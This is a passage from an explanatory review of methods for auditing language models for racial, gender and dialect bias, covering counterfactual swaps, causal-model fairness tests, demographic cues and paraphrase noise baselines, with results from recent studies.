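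If the line stays, Edward has led an association for women, which a reader may admire, find puzzling or take for a mistake. Changing it to "Men in Engineering" would not be equivalent, because women have such associations as a minority in the field. "Engineering Society" sounds neutral but may suggest a larger organisation and a bigger achievement. Deleting the line removes a leadership role, and the résumé may also score lower simply because it is shorter, since Chen and Xiao found that models preferred résumés with a completed final section.

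Suppose a model gives these invented scores out of 100:

| Name | Association | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | Women in Engineering | 70 |
| Edward | Women in Engineering | 66 |
| Edward | Engineering Society | 74 |
| Edward | None | 65 |
| Emily | Engineering Society | 74 |

If the auditor leaves the line alone, the model appears to favour the woman by 4 points. Substituting the Engineering Society makes it appear to favour the man by 4, and deleting the line puts the woman ahead by 5. The model is the same in all three tests. Each figure correctly describes one comparison, but none is obviously the effect of sex.

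Emily and Edward get the same score when both have led the Engineering Society, so the name makes no difference there, but the last row shows that Emily loses 4 points if her association was for women. An auditor who counts only a change of name as a change of sex would pass the model and treat the association as a proxy. By Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, taking part in such an association is part of what it means to be a woman in engineering, so a model that marks it down is acting on sex. The employer might answer that the Engineering Society has ten times as many members and is harder to run. Someone has to judge whether the two posts deserve equal credit, because running more swaps will not settle it.

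Mossé and colleagues describe a similar case with race. If an experimenter changes an applicant from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the name and the degree take on a different meaning.

### Changing perceptions, or changing parts

In 2011 the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed changing the race that a decision-maker, such as an employer, perceives, rather than the applicant's race itself. They called this a "shift in emphasis to perceptions of immutable characteristics". An experimenter can change this perception even though nobody can change a person's race. The perception also happens at a definite moment, so the applicant's schooling and work history, which came earlier, can stay fixed. Kohler-Hausmann, who disagrees with Greiner and Rubin, gives a careful account of their proposal.

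The proposal assumes that the application triggers a reasonably clear idea of "Black" or "white" in employers, and that this idea is much the same for all of them. It also assumes that it doesn't matter whether a name, a photograph or a conversation produced the perception, and that one employer's decision doesn't depend on which applications other employers received. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that people have such a simple idea of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart likewise object that there is no agreed perception of race to manipulate. The proposal is still the predominant view in causal inference, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), who note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

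In their 2016 article *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow instead treat race as several components, some of which an experimenter can change separately. As Mossé and colleagues summarise this view, racial discrimination occurs if any one of the components causes worse treatment. Emily's association could likewise be a component of sex, and an auditor could test its effect without claiming to have changed her sex. Sen and Wasow also prefer to speak of signals of race, because an experimenter controls the signal but seldom observes how it is perceived.

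This reply concedes much of the objection, since it gives up the idea of changing race as a whole. It also leaves open which features belong in the bundle. For example, marking down Spanish speakers is racial discrimination by definition if speaking Spanish belongs in the bundle, but is otherwise a penalty for language rather than race.

Mossé and colleagues argue that race can be a cause even though nobody can change it separately from its parts. They compare it to colour. A bird trained to peck at anything red will peck at a crimson card, and it is correct to say both that it pecked because the card was crimson and because the card was red. Nobody can make a card red without giving it a particular shade, but redness is still a cause. In the same way, race can be a general description of many specific features, and an experimenter changes race by changing some of them. On this account, the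 second premise of the objection fails because it is a mistake to treat a category and its components as separate items in a single model.

The general description works only if the specific features have similar effects. If crimson made the bird peck and scarlet did not, "red" would be the wrong description of the cause. Mossé and colleagues count a general cause as approximately valid if the average effect of the specific features is close to nearly all of their individual effects. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers an applicant's score by 5 points, a passage in dialect by 6 and the mention of a club by 5. The average is about 5.3, so it's fair to say that race lowers the score by about five points. If the three penalties are 0, 15 and 1, the average is again about 5.3, but that figure describes none of them, and the auditor should say instead that the model penalises the dialect.

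This seems the most useful of the replies for an auditor because it makes part of a philosophical dispute measurable. Someone still has to judge which features count as parts of race, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that different choices lead to different verdicts on whether discrimination occurred.

### When the decision-maker is a model

A language model reads text, which an auditor can edit exactly. If s is the original résumé and s′ is the edited one, the auditor can calculate the difference in the model's output, f(s) − f(s′), without defining race or imagining Lakisha as a white woman. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor compares averages.

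Some of Greiner and Rubin's assumptions are easier to satisfy in a model audit. Separate sessions do not affect one another if the model keeps no memory between them. The auditor can also check whether the kind of cue matters by signalling the same group with a name in one test and an explicit label in another.

Their central idea fits language models less well. A recruiter who sees the name Lakisha may form a belief about the applicant's race. A language model might respond to the name without internally classifying her by race, even if it could name her likely ethnicity when asked. Sen and Wasow's focus on signals avoids this problem, because the auditor knows exactly which words changed.

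The social-construction objection does not apply to the causal claim "changing the name lowered the score by five points." "The model discriminates by race" is a stronger claim, because it also requires that the name stands for race in this setting and that the difference in treatment is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann says much the same about experiments on employers.

Her view also changes how to interpret a name swap that doesn't change the model's output. For a constructivist, the associations, neighbourhoods and ways of speaking that the swap leaves in place are part of race, not just proxies for it.

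### Counterfactual fairness

Another response is to let the rest of the applicant change too. In 2017 Matt Kusner and three colleagues introduced *counterfactual fairness*, which requires a prediction to be the same for a real person and for the person she would have been in another group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the person's other features, U for background factors that the attribute does not affect, and Ŷ(A←a, U) for the prediction when the attribute is set to a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

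P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′. Both sides start from the same facts about the same real person, who has features x and belongs to group a. On the right, the attribute changes to a′, and so do any features that depend on it.

The calculation needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that state how each feature depends on the others. It has three steps:

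1. *Abduction*: use the person's actual features to work out her background factors U.
2. *Action*: set the attribute to its other value.
3. *Prediction*: keep U, recalculate the features, and run the predictor on them.

Suppose a college admits anyone who scores at least 60 on a test, and that scores follow the equation

score = 60 − 10A + U

where A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with A = 1 scores 55, and the college rejects her. If an auditor changes only the label on her form, her score is still 55 and the college still rejects her.

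For the causal counterfactual, abduction gives 55 = 60 − 10 + U, so U = 5, meaning she scored 5 points higher than the equation predicts for her group. Action sets A to 0. Prediction gives 60 + 5 = 65, and the college admits her. The college's rule is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though it does not use group as an input.

That verdict depends on the 10 in the equation. Her counterfactual score is 55 plus whatever penalty the analyst assumes, so the college admits her if the penalty is 5 or more and rejects her if it is smaller. The analyst can't determine the penalty from the test results alone. Suppose the two groups average 60 and 50. Group membership might cause the whole 10-point gap. Or it might cause only 4 points of the gap, while the other 6 arise because more of the disadvantaged group happen to live in a region with poor schools. The averages are the same either way,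 but in the second case her counterfactual score is 59, and the college rejects her again.

Whether to count the region separately depends on the same dispute about whether race or sex can be changed while everything else stays the same. If the group lives in the region because of past segregation, one analyst will treat the region as an effect of group membership and include its 6 points. Kohler-Hausmann might say that living there is part of what membership means.

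The counterfactual fairness formula keeps only a person's background factors fixed and recalculates the features that depend on the attribute, such as race or sex. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe it as assuming that everything else about the person remains the same, which is true of a label swap but not of the formula. Their broader complaint still applies, as does Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's, because the formula has a separate term for group membership, which an analyst can switch from 1 to 0 without changing what the other terms mean.

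### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the test in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) with Kohler-Hausmann's criticism in mind. They call their aim "fairness given the difference", a phrase they credit to her remarks on a 2021 conference panel. Ordinary *situation testing* takes a person who complains of discrimination, finds similar people inside and outside her group, and compares the decisions they received. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that this comparison is unfair if her group membership has already lowered her salary or grades, because she may have had to work harder than a man with the same salary or grades.

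Their test needs a record of decisions, the model that made them and an assumed causal model. For a woman whose loan application a bank has rejected, it works as follows:

1. Find the k women in the data whose finances are most like hers. These form the control group.
2. Use abduction, action and prediction to calculate the finances she would have had as a man.
3. Find the k real men whose finances are most like those of this imagined man. These form the test group.
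4. Subtract the share of the test group that the bank rejected from the share of the control group that it rejected.

Ordinary situation testing differs only in that it selects the men most like the woman herself. (FlipTest finds its counterparts without a causal model.) A positive difference in rejection rates, women's minus men's, counts as possible discrimination, and a confidence interval shows whether it could easily be chance. If the bank rejected 12 of 15 women and 3 of 15 men, the difference is 0.60. With the usual 5% threshold, the lower limit of the interval is about 0.36, well above zero. The formula is unreliable at the extremes. If the bank rejected all 15 women and none of the men, the interval would have zero width, even though a sample of 30 people is too small to establish the difference exactly.

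Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried the method on 5,000 invented loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. It doesn't consider sex, but the equations that generate the data lower women's salaries by $15,000 on average, and lower their balances too. In one example, a woman earning $35,000 becomes a man earning $50,796 with a balance of $13,852. The bank would reject him too, because his total is about $120,000, so the method does not always find discrimination when the counterpart is better off.

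With groups of 15, the new test flagged 288 women, including all 55 flagged by ordinary situation testing. A literal label swap would have flagged nobody, because the bank's rule doesn't use sex. Ordinary situation testing still flagged 55 because the nearest available men didn't have exactly the same finances as the women. In those cases, the men earned about $1,800 more on average than the women in the control groups, which can matter near the cut-off.

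In the cases that only the new test flagged, the bank had rejected 92% of the women in the control groups. It had also rejected 99% of the men with similar finances, so the ordinary test did not flag these cases. The new test used men who resembled the women's imagined counterparts, and the bank had rejected only 5% of them.

The researchers also compared their method with counterfactual fairness. Replacing a woman's figures with her counterpart's changed the bank's decision for 376 women. A version of the new test that includes the woman and her counterpart in their groups flagged all 376 and another 44. For those 44, the bank made the same decision about the woman and her counterpart but treated the people around them differently. Only 272 of the 420 differences were statistically significant, which weakens the evidence from the extra cases.

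The second trial used real data on 21,790 American law school applicants, with an admissions rule that Alvarez and Ruggieri made up from grades and test scores. For race, the new test flagged 256 applicants and the ordinary one 33. For sex, the new test flagged 78 and the ordinary one 77, but the ordinary test had more statistically significant cases, 57 against 43. The new test's advantage therefore depends on the attribute. Presumably sex had little influence on grades and scores in the assumed causal model, so a woman's imagined counterpart had much the same record as she did.

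The researchers then tested non-white women for discrimination by race and by sex separately, and only 8 showed it in both tests. When the researchers treated "non-white woman" as a single category, the number rose to 130. Most of the additional women were missing from the first count because the separate sex test found almost no gap for them. Some of the increase comes from the procedure, since the combined test compares non-white women with everyone else, including white women and non-white men. Even so, an auditor who swaps one attribute at a time could miss how a model treats people who belong to two groups.

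All these counts depend on the assumed causal model. In the loan trial, the model was correct because the researchers had used it to generate the data. Nobody can be sure that a model is correct for real applicants, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there may be no true model. They want the parties to a dispute to agree on one, but a bank and a rejected applicant have opposite interests in how large the assumed penalty is. The researchers also concede that the test can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy, since an analyst who assumes that being a woman lowers a person's salary will tend to find that a bank relying on salaries disadvantages women. They answer that the outcome still depends on how much weight the bank gives to salary, and that a positive result is only the start of a legal case, in which the bank could defend its use of salary as a business requirement.

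The method targets what European law calls indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group. It does not replace an attribute swap, and it answers only part of the objection. It accounts for the link between a woman's sex and her salary, but it still treats sex as a separate cause of salary, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the two can be separated so neatly.

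This method would be much harder to apply to résumés than to loan applications. The bank used two numbers, each with its own equation. For Emily's résumé, an auditor would need a model of which associations she would have joined as a man, which jobs she would have held and how she would have described them. A language model could quickly write such a résumé, but its choices would replace the causal model, and nobody would have stated or agreed to the assumptions behind them.

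## Names, dialects, labels and personas as stand-ins for a group

An auditor of a language model can change only a cue in the text, not a person's race or sex, and every cue also signals other things. "Lakisha" suggests a Black woman, but it may also suggest that she grew up in a particular decade, region and social class. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" changes all of these suggestions, so any of them could cause a drop in the model's score.

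Published name lists used to signal race differ a great deal in what else they signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) takes names from three lists that researchers use to represent Black and White Americans. The Black men's names on one list include Jamal and Tyrone. Another list includes Roosevelt, Ulysses and Napoleon, which suggest an older man, and the third includes Mamadou and Ibrahima, which suggest a family from West Africa. The White names on the third list include Yitzchok and Binyomin, so some of its Black–White comparisons are also comparisons with Orthodox Jews.

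A name chosen to signal class may also be rare, so a model that treats it differently from common names may be responding to its rarity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) controlled for this by comparing ten Chilean surnames associated with the elite with ten rare surnames that had no assigned status, as well as with common surnames. The eight models tested had to estimate which universities and schools people with each surname attended. All of them linked the elite surnames to high-status institutions more than they did the rare ones, so rarity didn't explain the association.

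The same surnames hardly affected the models' decisions about invented applicants. In five of the eight models, the difference between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. But one model, Qwen 3.7 Max, gave lower scores to profiles with any kind of surname. Compared with the same profiles without names, its scores were 2.7 points lower with elite surnames, 3.3 points lower with common ones and 5.8 points lower with rare ones. An auditor who only swapped one surname for another would have missed this general penalty.

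### Four cues for the same group

Many audits use one kind of cue and treat the result as a finding about the group. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues lead to the same finding. They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. In these questions, a user describes a symptom and asks whether to see a doctor, lists qualifications and asks what salary to request, or describes a dispute and asks whether the other side is breaking the law.

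They expanded 501 original questions into 14,440 and added four kinds of cue:

- *Name*: a note tells the model that the user's name is, for example, Tyrone.
- *Explicit label*: a similar note describes the user as "a Black male".
- *Earlier conversation*: the question follows a real chat between a language model and someone from the group.
- *Dialect*: the question itself is in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. "I have had unexplained weight loss" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss".

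The dialect cue applied only to race. The researchers gave 14.8 million prompts, counting every version, to two small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

They then measured how each cue changed the answers. Write y(p, c) for a model's average answer to question p with cue c, and y(p, 0) for its average answer with no cue. The shift is

Δ(p, c) = y(p, c) − y(p, 0)

Two cues have a high correlation if they raise and lower the answers to the same questions. For race, the average correlations were:

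| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, different name lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, different sets of earlier conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| **Same group, different kinds of cue (overall)** | **0.66** |
| **Different groups, same kind of cue** | **0.98** |

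The last two rows show the central result. A model's responses to a Black name were more like its responses to a White name than like its responses to a passage in AAVE, so how a prompt signalled the group affected the responses more than which group it signalled.

A correlation of 0.98 between groups doesn't rule out bias, because a correlation ignores any constant gap. If a model told every user labelled Black to ask for exactly $5,000 less than the same user labelled White, the correlation between the two sets of shifts would be 1.

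The correlation for dialect may also be too low. For each question, the researchers could average the answers over 100 Black names from each list, but they had only one AAVE version, which they ran three times on the small models and once on GPT-5.2. Random variation in so few answers lowers the correlation even if dialect and names have the same underlying effect. This can't explain the whole pattern, because names and explicit labels both came in many versions and still had a correlation of only 0.84.

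### When the direction of bias reverses

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether the choice of cue would change an audit's conclusion. For each cue, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means equal average outcomes. They did this for three models and three kinds of advice, which gave nine ratios per cue.

OLMo 2 recommended salaries 8% lower to users who wrote in AAVE than to users who asked the same question in standard English, a ratio of 0.92. With another cue, the ratio was 1.006, slightly in favour of Black users, so an auditor could have reported a bias in either direction depending on the cue.

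In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. But with so many prompts, even tiny differences could count as reversals. For Llama's legal advice, the ratios ranged from 0.950 to 1.000, or from a 5% disadvantage for Black users to practically none.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that a single cue would give a different verdict from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Some of these disagreements are milder, with one cue showing a gap and the majority showing none. The majority also leans toward names, because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were name lists that behaved almost identically. That helps explain why names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect disagreed in six of the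 nine combinations for race.

The results differ partly because models don't infer race from every cue. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of the prompts with an explicit Black label. For Black names, the share was between 8.6% and 35.6%, depending on the list. It was 9.7% for dialect and about 0.2% for earlier conversations with Black users. If a name swap changes nothing, the model may be treating the two groups equally, or it may not have inferred race from the names.

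But a model can respond to a cue without inferring the group from it. OLMo 2 never predicted that a user writing in AAVE was Black, but its advice changed more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. The model could have been responding to the grammar alone.

The cues also changed the prompts in other ways. Questions with no cue averaged 42 words. Adding an earlier conversation raised the average to 182 or 288 words, depending on the source of the chats, and made the text more polite and more positive in tone. In a smaller test on GPT-5.2, the average recommended salary ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600 across eight conditions, including one with no cue. Repeating the same prompts changed the averages far less, so random variation between runs can't explain that range.

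Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a wider range of questions in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* and also found that the cue matters. Their correlations between cues were much higher, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they compared the answers themselves rather than how each cue shifted them. A question with an obvious answer will usually get that answer under any cue, which raises the correlation without revealing much about bias.

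Weeber and colleagues' tests for differences between groups are more informative. They covered 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. When the name was in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, groups differed significantly in only one combination. When users stated their own age, gender or race, groups differed in 20. Earlier human conversations, which the researchers consider the most realistic cue, produced differences in nine. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

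The direction also changed in a task that used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers checked whether the models agreed with the forum's verdict. Earlier conversations tended to make the models more accurate for Black users than for White users, while explicit statements of race had the opposite effect. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat such a statement as a request for personalised advice. That would make explicit labels a poor guide to how the model treats the many users who never mention their race.

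### Dialect experiments since 2024

Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialect with the *matched guise* technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They took 2,019 tweets in AAVE, each with a translation into standard English, and put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They also ran a version with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because speakers of different dialects often talk about different things.

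The models they tested, from GPT-2 to an early GPT-4, are now old, but the contrast they found has shaped later work. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". Its strongest associations with people who wrote in AAVE included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAVE and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the models had to sentence a murderer to life imprisonment or death, they chose death for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in AAVE and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

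No court would decide a case this way, so the trials measure an association more than they predict a verdict. Hofmann and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the models responded negatively to any departure from standard English, and found that it could not adequately explain the stereotypes. They also compared GPT-3.5 with a predecessor trained without human feedback. GPT-3.5 had more favourable associations with African Americans as a named group, but its associations with African American English were no better.

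Newer models still respond to dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the people in short texts. One experiment changed the names in 211 biographical sketches. Another used 15 personal introductions and 20 messages, each written in both standard English and AAVE.

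When the question was whether to hire the person, Black names raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.1 percentage points on average, while writing in AAVE lowered it by 30.5 points. All 19 models showed both effects. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to discriminate by name, because such discrimination is easy to test for and attracts public criticism, and that they have overcorrected while leaving the penalty for dialect in place. The experiment fits this explanation but did not test it, since Törnberg did not examine how developers trained the models.

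The size of the difference is also uncertain. The two experiments used different texts as well as different cues, and the dialect result for hiring comes from only 15 pairs. Törnberg created the AAVE versions by systematically applying a list of grammatical features, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that denser use of such features strengthened the stereotypes. Real applicants may use fewer of them, especially in a job application. But the effects ran in opposite directions in all 19 models, which makes it hard to dismiss the contrast as chance.

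Comparing the dialects directly can increase the penalty. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured the gap between dialects with Cohen's d, which is the average difference in a pair's ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For DeepSeek-V3, d was on average 52% higher when the model rated both tweets together than when it rated each one alone.

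Kondapally and colleagues also labelled the dialects in some prompts. In side-by-side comparisons, the labels widened the gap in two of the three models. When the models rated tweets separately, labels made less difference and sometimes reduced the gap. The researchers present the increase as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings, but the two experiments used labels differently. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues added labels to tweets already written in AAVE. A model could have favourable associations with the words "African American" and still mark a tweet down further when a label draws attention to its dialect.

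A dialect penalty is harder to interpret than a name penalty. Not all Black Americans speak AAVE, and some people who speak it aren't Black. An employer might also say it wants formal writing from someone who will draft its contracts. Whether the penalty is racial discrimination depends on whether dialect counts as part of race, which Sen and Wasow treat as a bundle of components.

### Changing who the user is

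In a résumé audit, the cue describes an applicant whom someone else is judging, but a chatbot can also treat its own users differently. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, call fairness towards the user *first-person fairness* and fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges *third-person fairness*. Persona substitution can test first-person fairness by changing who the user appears to be while keeping the request the same.

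OpenAI researchers tested the company's own models using ChatGPT's ability to remember a user's name. They took the first message from real chats and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They could not replay whole chats, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. They then used a language model to compare the replies and check for harmful stereotypes.

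One request was for project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If Mary gets teaching projects and John gets engineering ones, the model may be relying on a stereotype. The difference could also be due to chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed results, such as engineering for Mary and teaching for John, from the rate of stereotyped ones.

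The team found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies to random English requests. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% for stories written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model the team singled out. Reply quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. The results for racial stereotypes are less certain, because the language model's ratings agreed less closely with human ratings on race than on gender.

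This is good evidence about stored names, since it uses requests that people actually made, but weaker evidence about how ChatGPT treats different groups. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name doesn't capture differences in how groups write or what they ask about. The later comparisons also suggest that a name in the background is one of the cues least likely to reveal a difference. ChatGPT may treat a user called Emily differently if she mentions that she is Black or writes in AAVE, and changing the stored name would not detect this.

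### Telling the model to play someone

Another kind of persona substitution changes who the model is told to be. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told models to adopt one of 19 identities, including "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican", and then asked them questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. In one of their instructions, they told the model to match the persona's "knowledge and abilities".

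The version of ChatGPT that the researchers mainly tested scored 33% lower on average with the physically disabled persona than with an able-bodied one, and did worse on 23 of 24 sets of questions. Refusals to answer made up 58% of its errors, some on the grounds that a disabled person could not do the mathematics. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, its answer was that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. GPT-4 Turbo was less affected, but its scores still dropped with 42% of the personas. These models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

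The wording of a role also affects how a model plays it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of prompt on five open models. The prompts assigned the role with "You are", with "Think of", or through a short interview. They described the person by surname and title, by a label such as "a Hispanic woman", or by listing categories such as race and gender. The models then wrote descriptions of themselves in character.

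In one extreme case, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its descriptions in a language other than English when the prompt was "Think of" followed by a label for a Hispanic person, although the instructions were in English. When the prompt used a Hispanic surname instead, the model wrote all of them in English. Models also sometimes treated surnames common among Black Americans as French. One description made a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" a history enthusiast from Paris.

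Surnames and the interview format both led to fewer stereotypes. Lutz and colleagues recommend that practitioners consider the interview format, but they call names "potentially useful but ethically fraught" and urge care. Surnames may have reduced stereotypes partly because the models didn't link them to the group, as often happened with first names in the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues. The survey results are consistent with this explanation. OLMo 2 7B's answers were closest to those of real members of each group, but using surnames did not bring them closer. Their average distance from the real answers was 0.14 with surnames in all three formats, and 0.12 when the interview format stated the person's race and gender.

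Gupta and colleagues' disabled persona shows why role-play can't replace a test of how a model treats users. A chatbot that refuses to solve an equation while playing a disabled person might still solve it correctly for a wheelchair user. The refusal reveals a stereotype about what disabled people can do, but when the model answers a user, it is supposed to use its own abilities, not the user's. A chatbot could also play a brilliant disabled mathematician convincingly and still give a disabled user a needlessly simple explanation, and only a test that changes the user can find that problem.

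The standard for a good result differs too. A user's race should not affect whether the chatbot solves her equation correctly. But if a researcher asks a model to answer an opinion survey as members of different groups, the answers should differ wherever the groups' real opinions do.

### What several cues can establish

An auditor who tests one cue can make a claim only about that cue. With Törnberg's names alone, the finding would be that models are slightly more willing to hire people with Black names. This would not mean that Black applicants have nothing to fear from these models, because dialect in an applicant's writing can reduce that willingness far more than a name increases it. Mossé and colleagues' test for using a general category is that the average effect should be close to the individual effects. Here the average is a penalty of about 14 points, which is close to neither effect,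 so the test clearly fails.

An auditor can claim more when different kinds of cue agree. Suppose that names, explicit labels and dialect each lower a score by about five points. Names may also suggest class, dialect changes the grammar, and a label might seem like a request for personalised treatment, but these side effects are unlikely to all be the same size. The group that the cues share is therefore the more likely explanation. Two name lists can't provide the same support, because they may share the same side effects. A correlation of 0.99 between lists shows that the result doesn't depend on particular names, but not that it would hold for another kind of cue.

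Using several cues also makes a finding of no difference more convincing, provided that the model recognises at least one of them. If GPT-5.2 gives the same advice under Black and White names, it may not have linked the names to race. That can't explain the result if the advice also stays the same under explicit labels, which the model recognised almost every time. Controls such as rare surnames and prompts with no name can rule out other explanations, and paraphrases can show how much of a difference comes from rewording alone.

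Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue's result along with the range, rather than a single combined figure. They also recommend choosing cues that people actually use, which vary by system. For a hiring tool, nearly every résumé that the employer hasn't anonymised includes a name, but few state the applicant's race. Chatbot users may never give their names, but every message shows how they write.

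## Telling a real effect from a model's ordinary instability

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions about patients, then the same questions with the patient's gender swapped. The model changed 14.9% of its answers. When the researchers instead kept the original gender and reworded one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%. The two rates differ by about seven questions, which could easily be chance. An auditor who ran only the gender swap might report that gender affects one answer in seven, which the comparison does not support.

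A swap always changes some words along with the attribute, and a model that scores two answers almost equally may switch between them after any small edit. Auditors therefore need a *noise floor*, the rate at which the model's answer changes when the input stays the same or differs only in irrelevant wording.

A model's noise floor can differ greatly depending on whether an auditor measures it by rerunning a prompt or by rewording it. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the urgency of 352 children's emergency cases. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same ratings in all five runs but changed 19% of them when the researchers added a note that the patient spoke English. An auditor who relied only on reruns would set the floor at zero and might attribute the whole 19% to the patient's language.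 Another model, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same rating in all five runs for only 4% of cases, so the team left it out of the bias tests.

### A paraphrase baseline matched for length

Paraphrases that change more of a prompt flip more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) flipped 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A gender swap may change only a few words, so comparing it with a heavily rewritten prompt would make the swap look harmless.

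Their method therefore matches the length of the two edits:

1. Calculate the share of tokens that the attribute swap changes in each prompt.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original prompt, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
3. Run the audited model on the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase.
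4. For each prompt, measure how far the swap moved the answer and how far the paraphrase moved it, and subtract the second figure from the first.
5. Test whether the average difference is greater than zero by more than chance would explain.

The flip rate is a crude way to measure how far an answer moved. If the model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still yes and nothing flips. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Write d for this distance, p for the original prompt, p′ for the swapped version and p″ for the paraphrase. Each prompt then gives one number:

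Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

A paired t-test checks whether the average of these numbers is above zero. The flip rate is a single figure for the whole set of prompts, so the researchers test it with a bootstrap instead. They resample the prompts with replacement 1,000 times and count how often the swap fails to flip more answers than the paraphrase.

In their simulations, the tests on probabilities reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate mostly missed. But many commercial providers do not share these probabilities, so an auditor with only black-box access may have to rely on flips.

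### Three earlier tests, run again with the baseline

The 2025 paper MedPerturb presents a set of medical cases and uses it to argue that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 cases, three yes-or-no questions about care and two Llama models. They either swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant words such as "maybe", or added exclamations and words such as "really". They measured the effect of each change in five ways and compared it with the paraphrase baseline, for 120 tests in total.

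Only five of the 120 tests were significant, all for the exclamations and all on the smaller model. No test found an effect of gender. The tests provide less evidence than their number suggests, since the five measures use the same answers, and 100 cases are too few to detect a small effect. The experiment does show that rerunning the same prompt is an inadequate control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than a rerun did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase did.

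DiscrimEval is a set of 70 important decisions about people that Anthropic created and used in 2023 to test for discrimination. Yang and colleagues made 14 contrasts between a white 60-year-old man and people of other races, genders and ages. Some raw effects were large. On the bigger Llama model, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. But none of the 14 contrasts was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The original study used a different model, so this result does not overturn its findings.

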